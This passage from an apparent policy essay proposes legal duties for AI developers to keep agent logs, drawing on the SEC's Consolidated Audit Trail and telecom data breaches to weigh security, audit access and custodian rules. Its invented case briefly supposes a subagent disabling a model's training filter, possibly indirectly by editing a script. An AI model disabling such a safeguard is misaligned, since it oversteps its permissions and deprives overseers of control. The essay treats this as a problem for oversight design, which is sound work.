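Removing the names did not end the dispute over the CAT. SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* still calls the database a rich target for hackers because it contains extremely sensitive information about orders. SIFMA also objects that regulators can download large parts of it into their own systems, which creates more places to steal it from, and would rather they analyse the data inside a secure workspace. The SEC asked the public how to stop an official from using the database to monitor someone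 out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". An AI inspector who hoped to work for a rival developer would present a similar danger.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking control of the database from the exchanges and associations that govern it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) puts their number at 29. Congress would pay for the database, and the public can comment on the proposal until 25 January 2027. The SEC aims to cut more than $100 million from annual operating costs, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). The American Securities Association, which had called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", welcomed the proposal. But exchanges and brokers would still report substantially the same data to the SEC or whomever it appointed, so the data would remain in one place.

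The rules for the CAT forbid anyone to use its data for commercial purposes or in private lawsuits. A logging law would need a similar rule, or a publisher suing over training data might demand every log entry from the agents that prepared the data. A complete ban could be unfair to someone injured by a faulty model who has no other evidence. The law could let a judge release particular entries in such a case, after the developer has had a chance to object.

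### What a thief could take

Stored call records have leaked on a large scale. In July 2024 AT&T disclosed that hackers had copied records of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers. The hackers took the records in April 2024, but most dated from May to October 2022 and would not have been there if AT&T had deleted them after a year. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that hackers linked to China had stolen call records from several telecom companies. Those hackers had also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders, so even data that officials obtain lawfully can become a target.

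A developer's logs would contain much more than call records do. An attacker who got into them might find research secrets and passwords that an agent had read in a configuration file.

If the company stores the encryption keys separately, a thief who copies the archive gets only unreadable files. Encryption does not stop a dishonest reader who has permission to open entries, but a daily limit on how many entries each reader can open would slow the theft. If a log held ten million entries and the limit were 500 a day, one reader would need almost 55 years to copy it all. Investigators could still search the whole log inside a closed workspace and open only the matches.

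Letting outsiders check the logs adds to the risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares auditors employed by the developer with outside firms and with a mixture of the two. Access to technical records such as logs makes an audit more reliable but puts the information at greater risk. Employees can work within the company's existing security, but outsiders may feel that the company is checking its own work. Outside firms look more independent, but the company has to share secrets with them or restrict what they see.

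Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief auditor inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. The most sensitive records could then stay with the internal auditors. They cite METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, in which METR relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions rather than direct inspection of the evidence. Such answers are not enough on their own for logs, because a company can answer honestly about a log that is incomplete. An outside specialist should at least choose some entries at random and read them on the company's premises.

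Developers' existing practices may answer the security objection. Anthropic had kept eleven months of contractors' conversations when it checked them for misuse, and it says it logs most of the internal traffic it does not monitor. Companies also have e-mails, code histories and test results that reveal many of the same secrets. A legal duty to keep logs therefore adds less risk than it would if companies deleted everything the same day.

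A legal duty to keep logs still adds some security risk. A company that keeps data by choice can delete them after a break-in at a competitor, or stop collecting passwords as soon as someone notices the problem, while a legal duty might forbid the deletion. A complete, searchable log is also more useful to a thief than the same facts spread across forty systems. The rule should let the developer black out passwords and other secrets that no investigator needs, as long as the entry shows what the developer removed. The remaining risk is a reason to secure the log well and destroy it on time, but a much weaker reason to keep no log, since the developer would still hold most of the material.

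### Who sees what in the invented case

Suppose the invented developer has a log custodian who does not report to the head of research, and a law lets officials issue subpoenas. After the tester's discovery in November 2026, the company might receive four requests for log entries.

| Who asks | For what | Who decides | What the reader sees | What stays sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's investigator | All changes to the model's training settings and data from January to June | The custodian | The time, session, permissions and exact edit | Prompts, outputs and people's names |
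| The same investigator | Session 5517 | The custodian, on written reasons | All nine hours, including the subagents, the approval and Engineer 204's name | The engineer's other sessions |
| The engineer's manager | Everything the engineer asked in 2026, for a performance review | The custodian, who refuses | Nothing | Everything |
| An official | Session 5517 and the list of changes | The developer, or a judge if it objects | A signed copy with proof that the entries belong to the log | Other sessions; code that has nothing to do with the filter |

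The investigator does not yet know the cause, so they start with the list of changes. Suppose it contains 240 changes, including the filter edit. That edit gives the investigator a specific reason to open the session. This process requires the log to have a separate key for the details of each edit, so that the custodian can reveal a change without revealing the conversation that led to it.

The engineer's private question to the model at 12:40 stays sealed throughout, as do the recruiter's records. The company should tell the engineer that someone has read the session as soon as telling them would no longer harm the investigation. The CJEU requires the same of police who obtain phone records. The company may also use what the session shows about the approval to decide whether the engineer acted carelessly, but it may not then search a year of prompts for other mistakes.

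Strict access rules could also protect the company from embarrassment. If the subagent had turned off the filter indirectly, by editing a script, the list might not include the change, and the investigator would have to ask for more entries. A custodian who wanted to please management could refuse the request as too broad. The custodian should therefore have to put each refusal in writing, and the investigator should be able to appeal to the board or the regulator. If the company were about to release the damaged model, the custodian could open the session at once and have someone independent review that decision the next day.

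The investigator's working copies also need a deletion date. Otherwise the nine hours of session 5517 could remain in a shared folder for years after they were deleted from the log.
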